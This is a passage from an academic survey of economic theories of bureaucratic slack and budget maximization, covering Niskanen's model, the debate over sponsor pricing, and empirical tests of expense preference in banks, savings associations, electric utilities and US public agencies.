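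This partly offsets Breton and Wintrobe's prediction. Waste is harder to find, but the committee has more reason to look for it. Which effect is larger depends on the program.

Even a committee that dislikes waste may do little about it, because oversight takes time that a legislator could spend on services for his own district, while the savings go to taxpayers everywhere. Niskanen modeled a legislator who divides his time to win the most votes, and assumed that the excess cost of a service is inversely proportional to the hours spent monitoring it. The best number of hours for the legislator then rises with the square root of his district's share of taxes. An average House district pays about 1/435 of federal taxes, so the excess cost would be about 20.9 times (the square root of 435) what it would be if the district received all the savings.

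Niskanen did not believe the real loss was so large. Party leaders reward members who do oversight, and the leaders control some of the staff themselves. The calculation also depends on an assumed link between hours and savings, for which he gave no evidence, but it explains why a legislature might complain constantly about waste and still spend little time looking for it. His suggested remedies included cash prizes for the legislators who did the most effective oversight, and income tax for legislators at double the normal rate.

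### Rival suppliers

A rival can restrain a bureau even if no one audits the bureau. The formula for *B* describes what the council would pay this bureau, which depends on the council's alternatives, such as a contractor, a neighboring bureau, or the same bureau under new managers. Niskanen pointed out that a bureau can capture only the part of the sponsor's gain that the sponsor could not have obtained elsewhere.

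In the simplest case, a contractor will repair any number of bridges at a fixed price. The council will then pay the bureau no more than that price for each repair, so *b* is zero and *a* is the contractor's price. For an official who gains only from the discretionary budget, the ratio of surplus to minimum cost becomes

(*B* − *C*)/*C* = (*a* − *c*)/(*a* + *c*).

Suppose the bridge bureau has *c* = 20 and *d* = 1, and the contractor charges 60 per bridge. The official still repairs 20 bridges at a minimum cost of 800, but he can charge only 1,200. His surplus falls from 800 to 400, or from 100% to 50% of minimum cost. The council gains 400 without giving the contractor any work, because at a price of 60 it wants only the 20 repairs that the bureau supplies. If the contractor charged 30, the official would repair just 5 bridges, with a surplus of 20% of minimum cost, and the council would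 buy the rest from the contractor.

This argument led Niskanen to oppose merging agencies that did similar work, which commissions on government organization often recommended to improve coordination and save on overheads. He thought a merger would make it harder for Congress to find out what the work should cost, and would leave officials with less to gain from competing on efficiency. In 1968 he had instead proposed letting bureaus take over one another's products, with antitrust rules to stop them from dividing up the work.

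Conybeare lists several drawbacks of rivalry between bureaus. The sponsor has more bureaus to monitor, the bureaus spend money promoting themselves, small bureaus may lose economies of scale, and two rivals may collude. Niskanen expected competition to make bureaus more efficient but still to leave them producing too much. Conybeare traces that pessimism to an example in the 1971 book, in which the committee reviewing the rival bureaus wants the same things as the bureaus. A committee that wanted value for money could use the competition to get lower costs and a smaller program.

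### A sponsor that sets a price

So far the council has stated what it would pay for each possible program and then accepted whichever one the bureau picked. Miller and Moe call this irrational because the council does not even try to gain from the exchange. Conybeare makes a related complaint about Niskanen's comparison of the bureau with a private monopoly. Niskanen let the bureau charge the sponsor the full value of every unit, which economists call perfect price discrimination, but did not give the monopolist the same power. This made the bureau's output look larger relative to the monopolist's.

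Thompson had already suggested in his 1973 review that the sponsor could defend itself by paying the same price for every unit. Miller and Moe worked out the results of two versions of this rule. In one, the council first reveals how many repairs it would buy at each price. In the other, the bureau must first state how many it would supply at each price, while the council keeps its demand secret. They assumed a budget-maximizing official, but noted that one who wanted slack would behave exactly like a profit-maximizing contractor. The table applies their formulas to the bridge bureau.

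| How the council buys | Official's aim | Repairs | Budget | Slack | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Total budget | 40 | 2,400 | 0 | 0 |
| All or nothing | Discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| One price, council reveals its demand first | Total budget | 25 | 1,250 | 125 | 625 |
| One price, council reveals its demand first | Discretionary budget | 13.3 | 978 | 533 | 178 |
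| One price, bureau states its supply first | Total budget | 20 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| One price, bureau states its supply first | Discretionary budget | 13.3 | 622 | 178 | 533 |

If a budget maximizer has to say how many repairs he will do at each price before the council chooses one, he tells the truth about his costs. He gets the largest budget by promising as many repairs as each price will cover, so the council learns his average cost at each level of output from his answers. The council then chooses 20 repairs at 40 each and keeps the whole gain of 800. An official who wants slack promises fewer repairs at each price so that he has money left over.

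When the bureau can make an all-or-nothing offer, the council gains nothing, whether the official maximizes the budget or the surplus. Under a single price, the council does much better with the budget maximizer, and the surplus-seeker repairs too few bridges. Contrary to the politics of the time, Miller and Moe concluded that if a legislature's committees represent it fairly, handing a bureau's work to a private monopoly would usually make the legislature worse off, because the contractor wants a surplus.

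The single-price defense works only if the sponsor can count what it is buying, so it is much stronger for bridge repairs than for national defense. In Miller and Moe's example, a congressional committee could order any number of Harrier aircraft at $4.6 million each, but the committee would still have a price only for equipment and not for security.

The sponsor must also stick to the rule. Miller and Moe show that if the sponsor reveals its demand and then lets the bureau quote a separate total for each program, the bureau can again capture everything. The sponsor could prevent this by keeping its demand secret, but it reveals something about what it values each time it approves a budget. Elections and changes in committee membership give it some protection, because they make its past choices a poorer guide to its next one.

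Niskanen had a different reason to expect sponsors to give in. The committee itself might want a large program. Miller and Moe tested this by dividing a legislature into three equal groups that share the cost equally. In their extreme case, the committee's group has two-thirds of the demand for the program, the middle group has one-third and the last group has none. The committee proposes a program, and the middle group votes for anything that leaves it no worse off. With a budget-maximizing bureau, the result is Niskanen's 40 repairs, even under a single price. The committee's group gains 1,333, the middle group breaks even, and the last group loses 1,333.

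Miller and Moe blame this result mainly on how the legislature organizes itself. Niskanen later conceded that sponsors are not passive, but he maintained that they bargain for their own members' interests rather than the whole legislature's. Both positions depend on an eager bureau and an eager committee, so they differ less than they seem to. Miller and Moe also add a case that Niskanen had missed, in which the legislature may buy too little because nearly all the demand is in the committee's group and the middle group has little reason to approve the program.

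### How much output is too much?

The right output is also open to dispute. With a single price and the council revealing its demand first, the budget maximizer repairs 25 bridges. Miller and Moe would call that too many, because the gap between value and minimum cost is greatest at 20. Conybeare would call it slightly too few, because he says Miller and Moe used the wrong supply curve for a competitive industry. Such an industry would expand until the price just covered average cost, which happens at 26.7 repairs in the example.

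The disagreement depends on why costs rise with output. If later repairs take more labor and steel, the extra cost is a real loss of resources, and 20 is right. If they cost more because a larger program bids up the wages of bridge workers, part of the extra cost is a gain to those workers. The council would still prefer 20, but the city as a whole might do better with more.

Conybeare also gives reasons why replacing a bureau with private firms might change output less than Niskanen's model implies. A postal sorting machine or a jet fighter has few other uses, so a new owner would save little by leaving it idle. A program may also benefit people outside the sponsor's territory, such as drivers from the next city who use the bridges. The sponsor ignores these benefits, so its demand is too low, and some output that looks excessive may be worth having.

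Waste has a similar effect, because a bureau that spends part of its budget on an oversized staff has less to spend on output. This reduces the overproduction that Niskanen warned about in 1971. Miller and Moe treated evidence of inefficient bureaus as support for his original model. Conybeare's reasoning suggests that such evidence counts against the model when costs limit a bureau's output, because waste then reduces overproduction.

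By 1975 Niskanen knew of several studies in which public bodies had higher costs than private firms doing the same work, but none that tested whether bureaus produced too much. He could not think of a decisive test. A researcher would have to know what the legislature would have bought if it had known the minimum cost, which nobody can observe. Slack is easier to test for, because a researcher needs only the cost of similar work in a comparable organization.

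## Tests of expense preference in banks and utilities, 1977–2007

Economists who wanted to measure slack started with private firms where, as in bureaus, nobody had much reason or ability to stop managers from spending. Williamson had expected managers to indulge their liking for staff and perquisites where owners and competitors put little pressure on them. Banks in small markets, savings associations owned by their depositors, and electric utilities with a local monopoly all fitted this description. Hundreds of these firms did much the same work, so economists could test whether the sheltered ones used more staff than the rest.

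Edwards (1977), in *Managerial Objectives in Regulated Industries*, began with American banks. Gropper and Oswald explain that banking at the time met almost all of the theory's conditions: one bank or a small group dominated some local markets, the law fixed key interest rates, regulators decided who could open a new bank, and shareholders did not run the larger banks.

Savings and loan associations, which take deposits and lend mainly for mortgages, allowed a different comparison. Some were stock companies owned by shareholders, and others were mutuals owned by their depositors. Depositors have very little control over a mutual's management and no shares to sell to a takeover bidder, so a manager who likes a large staff should find it easier to have one at a mutual.

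### Counting the staff

The usual test asks whether a sheltered firm employs more people than another firm with the same output and the same wages. Let *N* be the number of employees, *Q* the firm's output and *w* the local wage. *M* is 1 if the firm is sheltered and 0 if it is not. The researcher then estimates

ln *N* = *k* + *p* ln *Q* + *q* ln *w* + δ*M*.

The coefficient *p* accounts for the extra staff that a larger firm needs, and *q* for the tendency of firms to hire fewer people where wages are high. If δ, the coefficient of interest, is 0.10, sheltered firms have about 10% more employees than other firms of the same size facing the same wages. Economists call this an intercept test because *M* changes only the equation's intercept, or constant term. Some studies used payroll or spending on furniture instead of *N*, and many replaced *M* with the share of local deposits held by the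 three largest banks.

Edwards used bank data from 44 metropolitan areas, totaled by area, and *M* marked the areas where a few banks held more than a critical share of the market. Payrolls and prices were higher in those areas, but the banks' reported profits were not correspondingly higher. One would expect this if managers spent the gains from monopoly before they reached shareholders, but also if banks in those areas had higher costs for some other reason and charged more to cover them.

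Hannan and Mavinga (1980), in *Expense Preference and Managerial Control*, had a better design. They used 366 Pennsylvania banks in 1970 and looked at how widely each bank's shares were spread. Market power gives a bank money to waste, but an owner who controls the bank has reason not to waste it because the money is his. The extra spending should therefore appear where competition is weak and managers are in control. They found that manager-controlled banks in uncompetitive markets spent more on things managers probably like than owner-controlled banks in the same situation. The spending they examined included payroll, premises, and furniture and equipment. Higher costs in uncompetitive towns could not easily explain this, because they would affect both kinds of bank. Arnould (1985) reported a similar pattern at 170 banks in Michigan and Illinois, where chief operating officers received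 higher salaries and bonuses when ownership was dispersed and competition was weak.

Other researchers found no evidence of expense preference. Rhoades tested six broad measures of spending at 524 banks in 1978, from salaries and fringe benefits to office supplies and advertising, and reported in a 1980 article that none of them supported the hypothesis.

Smirlock and Marshall argued in 1983 that earlier studies had confused market power with size. Owners find a large bank harder to monitor than a small one, so if managers depart from profit maximization, they should do so more at large banks. A bank that dominates its local market is often large as well. In a sample of 97 banks from 27 metropolitan areas, they found that market concentration had no effect on the number of employees once they controlled for the bank's size.

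This result weakens the claim that monopoly was the cause, but it damages Williamson's theory less than it first appears to. In his theory, managers need some freedom from their owners, and a large, complicated bank can give them that even in a competitive market. The result also raises a doubt about Hannan and Mavinga's finding, since banks with widely held shares tend to be larger than banks with one controlling owner.

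### Mester's criticism

Early studies of savings associations mostly supported the expense-preference hypothesis. Verbrugge and Jahera, for example, compared 116 California associations in the mid-1970s and found that the mutuals spent significantly more on personnel than similar stock associations. Mester (1989), in *Testing for Expense Preference Behavior*, argued that the intercept test behind such findings was valid only if the associations' costs followed a very restrictive pattern.

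Williamson's manager hires as though an employee cost less than the actual wage. How many extra people he hires depends on how easily his firm can substitute labor for equipment and other inputs. The intercept test assumes that the extra hiring is the same percentage at every firm, so that a preference for staff raises the whole staffing line by a constant amount without changing its slopes.

The Cobb–Douglas production function, which economists often use because it is linear in logarithms, behaves this way. Suppose wages are half of total cost under this function, and a manager treats each dollar of wages as though it were 81 cents. For any given output, he will employ about 11% more people than a cost minimizer would, whatever the size of his association, and the intercept test would detect exactly that difference.

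With most other technologies, the response varies with firm size or local wages. A preference for staff then changes the equation's slopes as well as its intercept, so δ no longer measures that preference. A more serious problem is that δ can be positive even when there is no waste.

Suppose every savings association, mutual or stock, needs 10 employees to open and one more for each $10 million of deposits. All pay the same wage, and none employs anyone it does not need.

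| Association | Deposits ($ millions) | Staff needed and employed | Staff predicted from the stock associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Stock | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Mutual | 25 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Mutual | 400 | 50 | 42.4 |

The logarithmic equation fits these four associations perfectly, and δ implies that the mutuals have 18% too many employees. But the true relation between deposits and staff is curved in logarithms, and the mutuals happen to be the smallest and largest associations, where the curve rises above the straight line. The equation's control for size does not correct this error because it assumes a straight line.

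The error could be larger if mutual and stock associations also work differently. A mutual that serves many small savers over the counter needs more tellers per dollar of deposits than a stock association that deals with fewer and larger accounts. The test would count the extra tellers as evidence of the manager's tastes.

Researchers can check whether the restrictions hold by estimating a more flexible cost function, usually the translog. It adds squares and products of the logarithms of outputs and input prices, so the effect of size or wages can vary from firm to firm. Cobb–Douglas is the special case in which all the added terms are zero. In *A Multiproduct Cost Study of Savings and Loans* (Mester 1987), she had already fitted a translog function to California associations in 1982, and her tests rejected the more restrictive forms. In her 1989 article, she found that stock and mutual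 associations had different cost structures and that neither kind had a Cobb–Douglas technology, so the conditions for the intercept test did not hold. She then derived a more general test that did not need those conditions, and its results did not support the earlier conclusions about managers' preferences.

The criticism of the method is stronger than the new finding. Mester's sample of 149 associations in one state and one year was small for estimating a flexible cost function with many coefficients, so the test could have missed a modest amount of excess staff. But Blair and Placone's 1988 study of about 2,000 associations between 1977 and 1982 also found no effect of mutual ownership on personnel spending. However, Hasan and Lozano report in *Organizational Form and Expense Preference* (1999) that Mester's 1991 work did find that managers of mutuals chose an inefficient mix of outputs.

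The same problem affected research on the US central bank. Boyes, Mounts and Sowell concluded in 1988 that the Federal Reserve overspent on labor, as one might expect of an institution with no competitors and no profit motive. Their model assumed a Cobb–Douglas technology. Mester (1992), in *Further evidence concerning expense preference and the Fed*, tested that assumption on data for 1954 to 1989 and rejected it. Using a less restrictive test, she found no evidence of overspending.

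### Banks after deregulation

In the early 1980s, Congress removed many of the rules that had protected American banks and savings associations from competition. The limits on interest paid to depositors were gone by the end of 1986, and both kinds of institution could expand more easily into new places and lines of business. If managers had been using that protection to employ more staff than they needed, staff numbers should have fallen afterward.

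Gropper and Oswald compared 1,327 small and medium-sized banks in 1979–80 with 904 in 1985–86. After adjusting for size and business mix, they estimated that a bank had 2.6% to 3.2% fewer employees in the later period, or about four or five people at an average bank. They read this as a decline in expense preference. But their data did not identify the banks, so they could not tell whether those that faced the most new competition made the largest cuts.

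But they also found that spending on furniture and equipment, which managers are also supposed to like, rose by about 18%. Fewer people and more equipment could mean that banks were replacing clerks with machines. *Diffusion of Production Processes in Banking* supports this reading. It sorted banks by the technology their costs implied and found several technologies in use at once, with fairly large differences in cost. In states that allowed branches, the share of banks using the low-cost technology rose from about 54% in 1982 to over 68% in 1986. Competition may have sped up the change, but a bank that had not yet adopted a new method in 1980 was not necessarily overstaffed.

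The end of the interest-rate limits could also have reduced staff without reducing slack. A bank barred from offering depositors a higher rate can offer them a convenient branch and a short queue instead. Once it can pay the higher rate, it may need fewer tellers.

Gropper and Hudson (2003), in *A note on savings and loan ownership structure and expense preference*, studied several thousand savings associations over a similar period. They followed a method of Akella and Greenbaum, who had looked for expense preference in how much business an association did rather than in how many people it employed. A manager whose pay or standing depends on the association's size may take more deposits and make more loans than is most profitable, even if he uses his staff efficiently. In this model, higher wages raise the cost of doing business and should reduce its volume. If they reduce it less at mutuals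 than at stock associations, the difference counts as expense preference.

In 1979–80 the difference was 0.028 for loans and 0.050 for deposits. The coefficient on wages in the deposit equation was −0.102 for stock associations, so high wages reduced a mutual's deposits only about half as much as a stock association's. By 1987–88 the difference had fallen by 0.035 for loans, which eliminated it, and by 0.041 for deposits, which eliminated most of it. Gropper and Hudson's results were almost the same whether they assumed that associations had market power over borrowers or over depositors.

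The fall is clear, but managers' preferences may not have caused the original difference. A stock association can raise money by selling shares, while a mutual relies more on deposits. The equations have no separate term for a constant difference between the two kinds, so a mutual's greater need for deposits could appear as a weaker response to wages. The group of mutuals also changed, because a 1982 law made it easier for them to convert into stock companies. Gropper and Hudson say that deregulation was not the only change in those years and that their data cannot identify the exact cause of the decline.

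Evidence from Spain supports expense preference even after accounting for Mester's criticism. Hasan and Lozano compared commercial banks, which had shareholders, with savings banks, which they treated as mutuals, from 1986 to 1995. For each kind, they estimated a cost frontier, the lowest possible cost for a bank with given outputs and input prices. A bank's costs can exceed the frontier because of bad luck or inefficiency. To separate the two, they assumed that luck can raise or lower costs but inefficiency can only raise them.

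With a separate frontier for each kind of bank, inefficiency in non-interest costs averaged 0.127 for savings banks and 0.041 for commercial banks, or roughly 13% and 4% above the frontier. The data strongly rejected a shared frontier. Savings banks were also more inefficient in their spending on employees, even after Hasan and Lozano adjusted for size, branches and other bank characteristics. With a shared frontier, that adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Allowing for different technologies therefore strengthened the evidence in Spain, although it had removed the evidence in California.

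However, because the frontiers are separate, each savings bank's score shows how far it was from the best savings banks. It does not show whether a commercial bank could have done the same work for less. Savings banks had traditionally served households and small businesses in restricted local areas, so some may have had higher costs because of their location. Hasan and Lozano acknowledge that local conditions can affect such scores. Mutuals also do not do worse everywhere. Valnek found in 1999 that British building societies, which are mutual mortgage lenders, appeared to have outperformed retail banks with shareholders.

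### Too much capital or too many staff?

Electric utilities can waste money through expense preference, but they can also waste it by building too much plant to increase profit. A regulator typically lets a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs and earn a fair return on its invested capital. If that return is higher than the cost of capital, each additional dollar of plant adds to profit. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out this incentive to overbuild in the early 1960s.

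Suppose a utility's capital costs 8% a year and its regulator allows a 10% return. A $100 machine that saves $7 a year in wages is a bad investment, since the capital costs $8. But the utility can charge customers $10 a year for the machine, while the wage savings reduce their bills by only $7. Customers therefore pay $3 more, of which $1 covers the waste and $2 is profit, so shareholders have reason to approve of the manager's purchase.

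The Averch–Johnson bias comes from managers who serve their shareholders faithfully under a badly set rule. It leads to too much capital and too little labor, while expense preference leads to too many staff. Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues (1980), in *Regulation as a System of Incentives*, add that a profit-maximizing utility would have no reason to leave the extra plant idle as long as it was productive. Researchers cannot distinguish the two problems by looking at total costs. If they only count employees, they could miss excess staff at a utility that has also bought too many labor-saving machines.

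The remedies also conflict. Crew and Kleindorfer's *Managerial Discretion and Public Utility Regulation* (1979) models a utility whose managers value both profit and staff. If the regulator lowers the allowed return toward the cost of capital, extra plant earns less profit, so the managers have more reason to spend on staff instead. Czamanski and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can detect all waste should eliminate excess profit, but one who cannot may have to allow some, because beyond a certain point managers respond to a tighter limit by wasting more.

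*Efficiency measurement in the regulated sector* (Lawler, 1981) describes the trouble Massachusetts regulators had detecting waste. In 1974 the state's Department of Public Utilities ordered Boston Edison, which had asked for higher rates, to commission an independent study of its efficiency. The company submitted a consultant's report on its use of manpower, which the department accepted as a first step before asking for a study of top management. Boston Edison's next report did not cover top management, and the department called it "woefully inadequate". By then the department had granted about $120 million in rate increases. It decided that more orders would be futile and that a lower return would probably hurt customers eventually, so it raised the company's allowed return on equity by half a percentage point as an incentive to become more efficient.

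Lawler tried to supply the missing measurement. He found that Massachusetts utilities with larger staffs had higher costs per kilowatt, after allowing for differences such as fuel and type of customer. This is only weak evidence of waste, since a larger staff will raise costs unless it saves money elsewhere.

Shareholders had little reason to limit staff themselves, because an oversized staff costs them nothing if customers pay for it. Mixon and Upadhyaya (1999), in *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Attempts to Curb Expense Preference Behavior*, examined the pay of utility chief executives and found evidence that owners of regulated utilities have little incentive to use bonuses or stock options to discourage such spending. This helps explain why slack could survive in a utility, though it does not show how much there was.

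### Utilities that faced competition

A few American cities had two electric companies competing for the same customers. In Lubbock, Texas, for example, each company had its own lines, according to Reason magazine. In 1977 Primeaux compared municipal utilities that faced a rival with similar ones that did not, and found significantly lower costs per kilowatt-hour where there was competition. In 1985 Awh and Primeaux tested expense preference by comparing monopolies with duopolies, and Hasan and Lozano count the result as support for the theory. Cities with two companies were rare, though, and may have differed from other cities in ways that also affected costs.

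Much better evidence came from the restructuring of the electricity industry in the 1990s. Between 1996 and 2000, 23 states and the District of Columbia passed laws to open their markets to competition. Power plants would have to sell their output at market prices, and an expensive plant would run less often. In *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007) followed large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. They compared each plant with itself over time, which removed the effect of lasting differences in design, fuel and location. If a plant's capacity changed significantly, they treated it as a new plant.

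Investor-owned plants in the restructuring states cut employment by about 3%, and operating expenses other than fuel by about 5%, compared with investor-owned plants in other states. The cuts were 6% and 12% compared with plants owned by governments and cooperatives, which the reforms mostly did not affect. The smaller estimates may be too low, because utilities in other states may also have economized in case the reforms spread. Publicly owned plants had already begun to use more labor and materials, relative to investor-owned plants, in the late 1980s, so the second comparison may overstate the effect of the reforms.

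The savings were concentrated in plants that had used unusually large amounts of labor or materials before the reforms. These plants cut their use of those inputs by roughly 10% to 12%, while the leaner plants showed no measurable change. It is therefore unlikely that the wasteful plants had just had a few bad years, because then the lean plants' use should have risen toward the average.

Between 1990 and 1996, the cost of generating a megawatt-hour fell by 13.5% at utilities in the restructuring states and by 5.1% at utilities elsewhere. The costs of transmission and distribution, which the reforms hardly affected, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

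Utilities made most of their cuts before competition arrived. Fabrizio and colleagues find cuts when they date the reform from a state's first formal hearings, but the cuts are smaller and statistically uncertain when they date it from the passage of the law. In March 1994, when Massachusetts had only just begun its hearings, Boston Edison told investors that it was controlling costs in response to current and expected competition. Twenty years earlier, the state had been unable to get the company to measure the efficiency of its management.

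Utilities had another new incentive besides the prospect of competition. Many states froze electricity prices during these years, so a utility that cut its costs could keep the savings until the freeze ended. But Fabrizio and colleagues cite a study by Knittel which found that earlier price caps and freezes had generally produced no detectable gain in efficiency. A freeze alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation.

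### Slack without a proven preference

The power-plant study is less open to Mester's criticism than the bank studies because the technology stayed nearly the same. Engineers understood these plants well, and utilities had long shared detailed information about how to run them. If a plant produced the same amount of electricity with fewer people in 1997 than in 1992, it was probably overstaffed in 1992. Galdón-Sánchez and Schmitz found an even clearer case in iron ore mines, which faced much stronger competition after world steel production collapsed in the early 1980s. Labor productivity rose at unprecedented rates, mostly in mines that kept making the same products with the same technology.

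Even in power plants, some of the saving could have come from a change in the product. A company can cut maintenance crews and accept a greater risk of breakdowns, and Fabrizio and colleagues had no measure of whether a plant was available when customers most needed it. A failure on the hottest afternoon of the year would barely change a plant's annual output in megawatt-hours.

Like Williamson's field studies, the plant data do not show whether managers wanted the extra staff or merely tolerated it. Fabrizio and colleagues attribute their result mainly to managers avoiding effort. They found no measurable saving in fuel, which fits Williamson's theory because managers gain no status by burning extra coal. But with annual data, they could easily have missed a saving of half a percent or one percent, which would be valuable because fuel is a plant's largest expense.

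In sheltered firms, the average plant is overstaffed by a few percent and the worst by perhaps a tenth, which is less than the theory might suggest. Comparisons between different kinds of firm are the least reliable, because a savings bank with many tellers may be overstaffed or may have customers who want tellers. The same problem would arise in comparing AI-run units that use different models for similar work. Comparing the same plant before and after a change avoids much of this problem, provided someone also checks whether the plant is still doing the same job.

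## Tests of budget growth and slack in public agencies, 1984–1997

Researchers who tested these theories on government had less evidence to use than those who studied banks and power plants, because few agencies sell their output or have close rivals. They could still check an assumption behind Niskanen's original model, that officials gain something when their agency's budget grows.

### Do officials gain from larger budgets?

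In 1984, Hood, Huby and Dunsire found only a weak connection between growth in a British central government department's spending and gains for the people who worked there. Dunleavy later explained why, by separating the money an agency spends on itself from the money it passes on.

Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, tested more directly whether pay rose faster in US federal agencies that grew faster. They sampled 15,000 employees on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale for white-collar staff, in 1980 and 1985. After adjusting for differences between employees, they estimated how much pay had changed in each of 45 agencies and compared this with the growth of the agency's workforce. Only one of their many tests showed a statistically significant positive link. By that estimate, pay in an agency that doubled in size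 would rise by 4.4% relative to pay in an agency that did not grow. The link was no longer significant when they excluded the Department of Defense.

The pay rules explain most of this. Everyone on the General Schedule usually gets the same percentage raise, whichever agency they work for. Promotion depends so much on seniority that many people move up whether or not their agency expands, and outsiders can compete for new posts at every level. Between 1949 and 1990, the raises Congress approved rose with inflation but had no significant relation to growth in the number of General Schedule employees.

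These results count against the idea that ordinary civil servants want their agency to grow so that their pay will rise. They are weaker evidence about the senior officials in Niskanen's theory, because a gain for the few people at the top would barely change an agency's average. Another limit is that Johnson and Libecap measured growth in staff, whereas Niskanen's official wants a larger budget. The result for Defense is intriguing because Niskanen came to suspect that his years as a defense analyst had colored his view of officials. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so they have more reason to want it to grow than officials who can move to another agency. But Johnson and Libecap studied civilians, so their result does not confirm his explanation.

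Federal employees did get higher pay without growth when supervisors reclassified their jobs at higher grades than the work justified. A government review in 1983 judged 14.3% of the positions it audited to be overgraded. Johnson and Libecap estimate that this practice added 3% to a typical employee's salary between 1980 and 1985, on top of the raises Congress had authorized. Paying more for the same work is a form of slack, which fits the discretionary-budget theory better than budget maximization. However, the Congressional Budget Office thought supervisors were making up for federal pay that had fallen behind private pay. If agencies would otherwise have lost staff they needed, some of the extra pay was part of the minimum cost of doing the work.

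The evidence on pay also helps to test Friedman's example of Abe, who must spend nearly all of his $10 million on paper, and Bernie, who has $1 million and no duties. On the federal pay scale, buying more paper would probably do little for Abe's salary, so Friedman is right that a large budget alone may be worth little to him. Bernie is less realistic because, as Wyckoff points out, a sponsor will abandon a bureau that spends everything on slack. Officials also rarely choose between two such jobs. If Abe could take on a $1 million program for envelopes that came with a second assistant, he would want it under either theory. The theories' predictions differ only when growth would reduce his surplus.

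### Did spending behave as Niskanen predicted?

In *Budget maximizing governmental agencies*, McGuire (1981) had already tested the theory by looking at how public spending responds to costs. A budget maximizer whose output is limited by costs uses any saving to offer more work, so his budget should rise when the work becomes cheaper. If the first repair at the bridge bureau in the earlier example cost about 10 instead of 20, the head would offer 45 repairs instead of 40. The average cost would fall from 60 to 55, but the budget would rise from 2,400 to 2,475. Economists call demand elastic when a lower price raises total spending. McGuire found that existing research on public services did not support this prediction or a related one about how agencies hire.

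This is a problem for the 1971 model, but it does not prove that officials had other aims. A sponsor that bargains hard might keep the savings for itself, even if officials wanted to expand. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) makes the general point that any test of Niskanen's model must assume something about how the sponsor oversees the bureau.

Studies of grants gave the theory some support. Cities spend far more of a lump-sum grant from a higher level of government than of an equal rise in residents' income, even though the council could use the grant to cut taxes. Economists call this the flypaper effect because the money sticks where it lands. Wyckoff's *A Bureaucratic Theory of Flypaper Effects* (1985) showed that a bureau of Niskanen's type could cause it, and tested the idea on 115 small city governments in Michigan. The model explained capital spending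 well, but operating spending fitted better with the usual assumption that a city buys what its median voter wants. Since salaries are an operating expense, this result fits poorly with a theory that officials like large staffs.

*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of the theory and two decades of evidence, which The Monkey Cage calls mixed. One chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), covers the quantitative studies and cites Borcherding's estimate that rising public demand could account for only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials may explain some of the rest, but so may anything else that Borcherding's figures for income, wealth and population did not capture, such as pressure from interest groups.

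In 1975 Niskanen could not think of a decisive test of whether bureaus produce too much. Grossman, Mavros and Wassmer (1996), in *Public Sector Inefficiency in Large U.S. Cities*, attempted one with property values, using a method that Brueckner had developed. If residents value a city's extra services at more than the taxes that pay for them, homes there become more attractive and property values rise, whereas property values fall if residents value the services at less. At the best level of spending, a small change in spending has no effect on property values.

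Grossman and his colleagues used data on 49 large cities from four years between 1967 and 1982. Higher non-education spending was associated with lower property values, which suggests that the average city was spending too much. Education spending had no significant effect. Brueckner had found that communities in Massachusetts spent about the right amount, and Grossman and his colleagues think this is because those communities competed harder for residents and businesses. But the test cannot distinguish excess output from slack, because an unnecessary park and an unnecessary clerk both raise taxes by more than they benefit residents.

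### Wyckoff's slack-maximizing bureau

In his 1990 paper, Wyckoff tried to avoid having to find out what officials want. He assumed that they value both slack and a large total budget, and asked which becomes easier to get as a country grows richer. In his model, as in Niskanen's from 1971, the official can make the sponsor an all-or-nothing offer.

Suppose a department produces *q* units of security at a minimum cost of 1 each, and the legislature would pay at most 50 − 400/*q* for them. A budget maximizer expands to 40 units, where this payment just covers the cost. A slack maximizer stops at 20, where one more unit would add as much to the cost as to the budget. The table shows how each would respond if the legislature had 8 more to spend, or if the unit cost rose by 21%.

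| Conditions | Official's aim | Output | Budget | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Total budget | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Starting point | Slack | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Legislature has 8 more | Total budget | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Legislature has 8 more | Slack | 20 | 38 | 18 |
| Unit cost rises by 21% | Total budget | 30.5 | 36.9 | 0 |
| Unit cost rises by 21% | Slack | 18.2 | 28 | 6 |

The extra 8 could come from economic growth, or from a grant that the legislature would lose if it closed the department. The legislature can then pay 8 more for the same program and still be no worse off than without the program. The slack maximizer takes all 8 as slack and produces nothing more, while the budget maximizer produces 10 more units. The budget rises in both cases, so a researcher has to look at output to tell the two officials apart. When costs rise, output doesn't help much either, because both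 officials cut output and accept a smaller budget. For a service such as national security, whose output nobody can count, the researcher may be able to measure only the budget.

Wyckoff argues that officials who want both budget growth and slack will shift toward slack over time. Slack is a small part of most budgets, so a sponsor notices a percentage increase in slack less than the same percentage increase in the whole budget. He writes that raising the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by 10% is much easier than raising the Pentagon's budget by 10%. Over time, the sponsor also has more reason to watch the total budget than to look for slack.

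Rising costs could work against this shift. Public services tend to become relatively more expensive because their productivity grows more slowly than that of private industry. In Wyckoff's model, growth still favors slack if the ratio of the sponsor's income growth to the bureau's cost growth exceeds the share of the sponsor's income that the bureau takes. US national income had grown by about 3.1% a year and the relative cost of public services by no more than 2.5%, a ratio of at least 1.2. Defense, the largest department, had never taken more than 15% of national income since the war. Wyckoff therefore predicted that modern federal departments would be close to maximizing slack.

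In 1984 Cullis and Jones had used rising costs to reach the opposite conclusion. They assumed that officials maximize the total budget, which leads to waste only when the sponsor has no use for more output. As costs rise, bureaus can afford less output and no longer reach that point, so waste should disappear. Wyckoff's prediction also depends on what officials want. He rules out officials who care more and more about size as their budgets grow, which he thought unlikely because slack and budgets are both only means to things like salary and power. Both arguments therefore rest partly on assumptions about motive, and neither includes any measurement of slack.

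Wyckoff also warned that his result does not apply to local services. A resident who dislikes what the city offers can move elsewhere and take his income with him, so the city's officials cannot claim all of a rise in income. However, researchers mostly tested his theory on cities.

### Colleges and cities

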